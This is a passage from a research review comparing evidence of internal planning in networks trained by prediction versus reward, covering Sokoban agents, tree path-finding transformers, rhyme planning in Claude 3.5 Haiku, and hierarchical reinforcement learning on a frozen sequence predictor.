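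These are plans in the sense used for Sokoban, because the network represents later nodes on its path and its next output depends on them. The method also resembles that of the Sokoban network, which extends routes backward from targets and joins segments that started in different places. But it involves no search, because every node has one parent, so only one path leads up from the goal and there are no rival plans to evaluate. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards. They expect the method to vary slightly for other orders.

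A network can also write out its look-ahead. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the tree task in a one-layer transformer, which outputs the path from goal to root step by step and then reverses it. Each output becomes part of the next input, so the single layer can do over many steps the work that Brinkmann and colleagues' network must do across its layers before giving its first answer.

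### Planning in language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by minimizing log-loss. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's processing of a prompt reveals about what it will compute later in its answer. They trained small transformers from scratch, some to predict the next token and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once. They used a separate network to compress blocks of activations into a small set of codes, then measured the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for each later step of the answer.

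The planning horizon depended on the task. In an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, there was about a fifth as much information about a step ten tokens ahead as about the first step. In a path-finding task on graphs, the information stayed high over the whole path. For short paths, the prompt's codes held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as they would if the network worked backward from the goal. Training on several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

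Each graph contained two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. Among the problems that a model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's codes held about the correct path that the model did not take and about the decoy:

| Path length | Training target | Information on unused path ÷ information on decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
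| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The models thus retain some information about the alternative path, more clearly when paths are short. This doesn't show that they compare the two correct paths, because a network that traced back from the goal would reach both and miss the decoy without ranking anything. The study is correlational, since the researchers never changed an activation to see whether the answer changed. They use the measure only for comparisons within a setting.

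Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, as it completed rhyming couplets. Before the model wrote the second line, its activations already represented candidate words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the chosen word or inserted that of another, the model often wrote a line that led to a different ending. This meets both conditions for a causally represented plan; here the plan is for a rhyme word rather than a box move. But Claude 3.5 Haiku went through further training after it learned to predict text, so the experiment cannot show which stage of training produced the plan.

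Human writers choose rhymes before they reach them, and a model must account for that to predict their lines well. In the other cases, the path, the chess search and the expert's action also lead towards a goal, so the data already contain the results of planning or of knowing the answer. Training with log-loss can make a network reproduce the computation needed to predict such data, but none of these experiments shows it producing plans from data without goal-directed structure.

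### Reward applied to a trained predictor

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) separated prediction training from reward training in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They recorded expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained a sequence model with log-loss to predict the agents' next actions and observations, without showing it rewards or the intended order.

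The grid model's activations came to represent the agent's destination. As the agent made more moves, a linear probe became more confident in the correct destination, much as a posterior over tasks sharpens with evidence, though here the belief is about another agent's goal.

To test whether the model could act on such a goal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a small linear change in the middle of the network:

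e ← e + U e

Here e is the vector of activations at one step, and each subgoal has its own matrix U. The matrices were trained on further expert behaviour with the model's own weights frozen. Applying them in the right order made the model complete new combinations of subgoals, in sequences longer than any in its training, with a high success rate. The information was readable from the middle layers to the last, but control worked best in the middle layers. The Sokoban agent showed a similar mismatch between where its plan was easiest to read and where edits worked.

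This is causal evidence of goals that last over many actions, but weaker evidence of plans, because the researchers decoded the current subgoal and not the moves that would reach it.

The next step removed the subgoal labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned by log-loss to produce the matrices from a short code z and to decide when to change the code:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

A new candidate z̃ replaces the old code when β is near 1, and the old code stays when β is near 0. During this training the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded sequence, including future steps. Its switches lined up almost perfectly with the expert's changes of subgoal.

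Kobayashi and colleagues introduced reward only after pretraining, and gave it once, for completing an entire new sequence. They first tried a standard method that adjusts the predictor's weights based on whether its sampled actions succeed. The pretrained model succeeded by chance about once in a million attempts, so it received almost no signal and did not improve. Their own method froze the predictor and used reward to train only a new policy that chose codes z. That policy learned to solve the tasks at a high rate, while every alternative they tried still failed after a million episodes.

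One of those alternatives, which had to choose a new code at every step, began with a high success rate, but reward training did not improve it much, probably because it had to work out which of many choices had earned the reward. Another trained the predictor and the metacontroller together from the start, and its success rate stayed close to zero because its codes no longer matched subgoals. Training the predictor first and then leaving it unchanged made the subgoals available.

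Reward training therefore left the predictor unchanged and taught an added policy which subgoal to pursue next. The designers built the interface between the predictor and the policy, and they chose tasks that suited it, each a chain of separable subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage outside this controlled setting.

Comparisons of language models support the same conclusion. "Thinking" models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, typically because they were rewarded for correct answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a model trained only to predict text writes the answer. A thinking model's activations determine when to add steering vectors that trigger particular kinds of reasoning step. On mathematics problems, the hybrid closed up to 91% of the performance gap between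 the two models. It did so without changing any weights and steered only about 12% of tokens.

This suggests that training on prediction had already taught the model most of the reasoning steps and that later training mainly taught it when to use them. The 91% is the best result among several pairs of models, and the timing came from the thinking model, so the result does not show that the base model could organise the steps alone. The result also covers only written reasoning, so it leaves open whether reward training changed how far ahead the model plans within its activations.

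### The missing Sokoban control

No published study seems to have trained a DRC, or a similar recurrent network, on Sokoban by log-loss and then examined it for plans. The comparison between prediction and reward training is therefore still confounded by differences in architecture and task. Leela and the path-finding network are transformers without a memory that persists between moves, and they were trained on different problems from the Sokoban agent.

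A direct control would keep the DRC(3,3) architecture and the training levels and change only the objective. The choice of target would matter a great deal:

- Moves of a strong player: the network would have to predict pushes whose purpose appears only many moves later. The tree and chess results suggest that it would learn routes.
- The next board, given the current board and the move: the outcome depends only on the player's square and the two squares ahead of it. The network could reach the minimum loss with the rule for a single push and no routes at all.

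A predictor trained on moves from Taufeeque and colleagues' agent would also have to learn when that agent walks in circles before a push. Shortest solutions from A\* contain no such cycles.

A network trained to predict moves might also treat equally good routes differently from a reward-trained one. If the player in the data takes each of two such routes half the time, log-loss is lowest when the network gives each first push a probability of one half, which would favour keeping both routes active until the player commits to one. Either route brings the same reward, but an agent that starts one and then drifts to the other gets less. Applying the same probes and edits to both networks would show whether the suppression of the weaker route depends on having to act.
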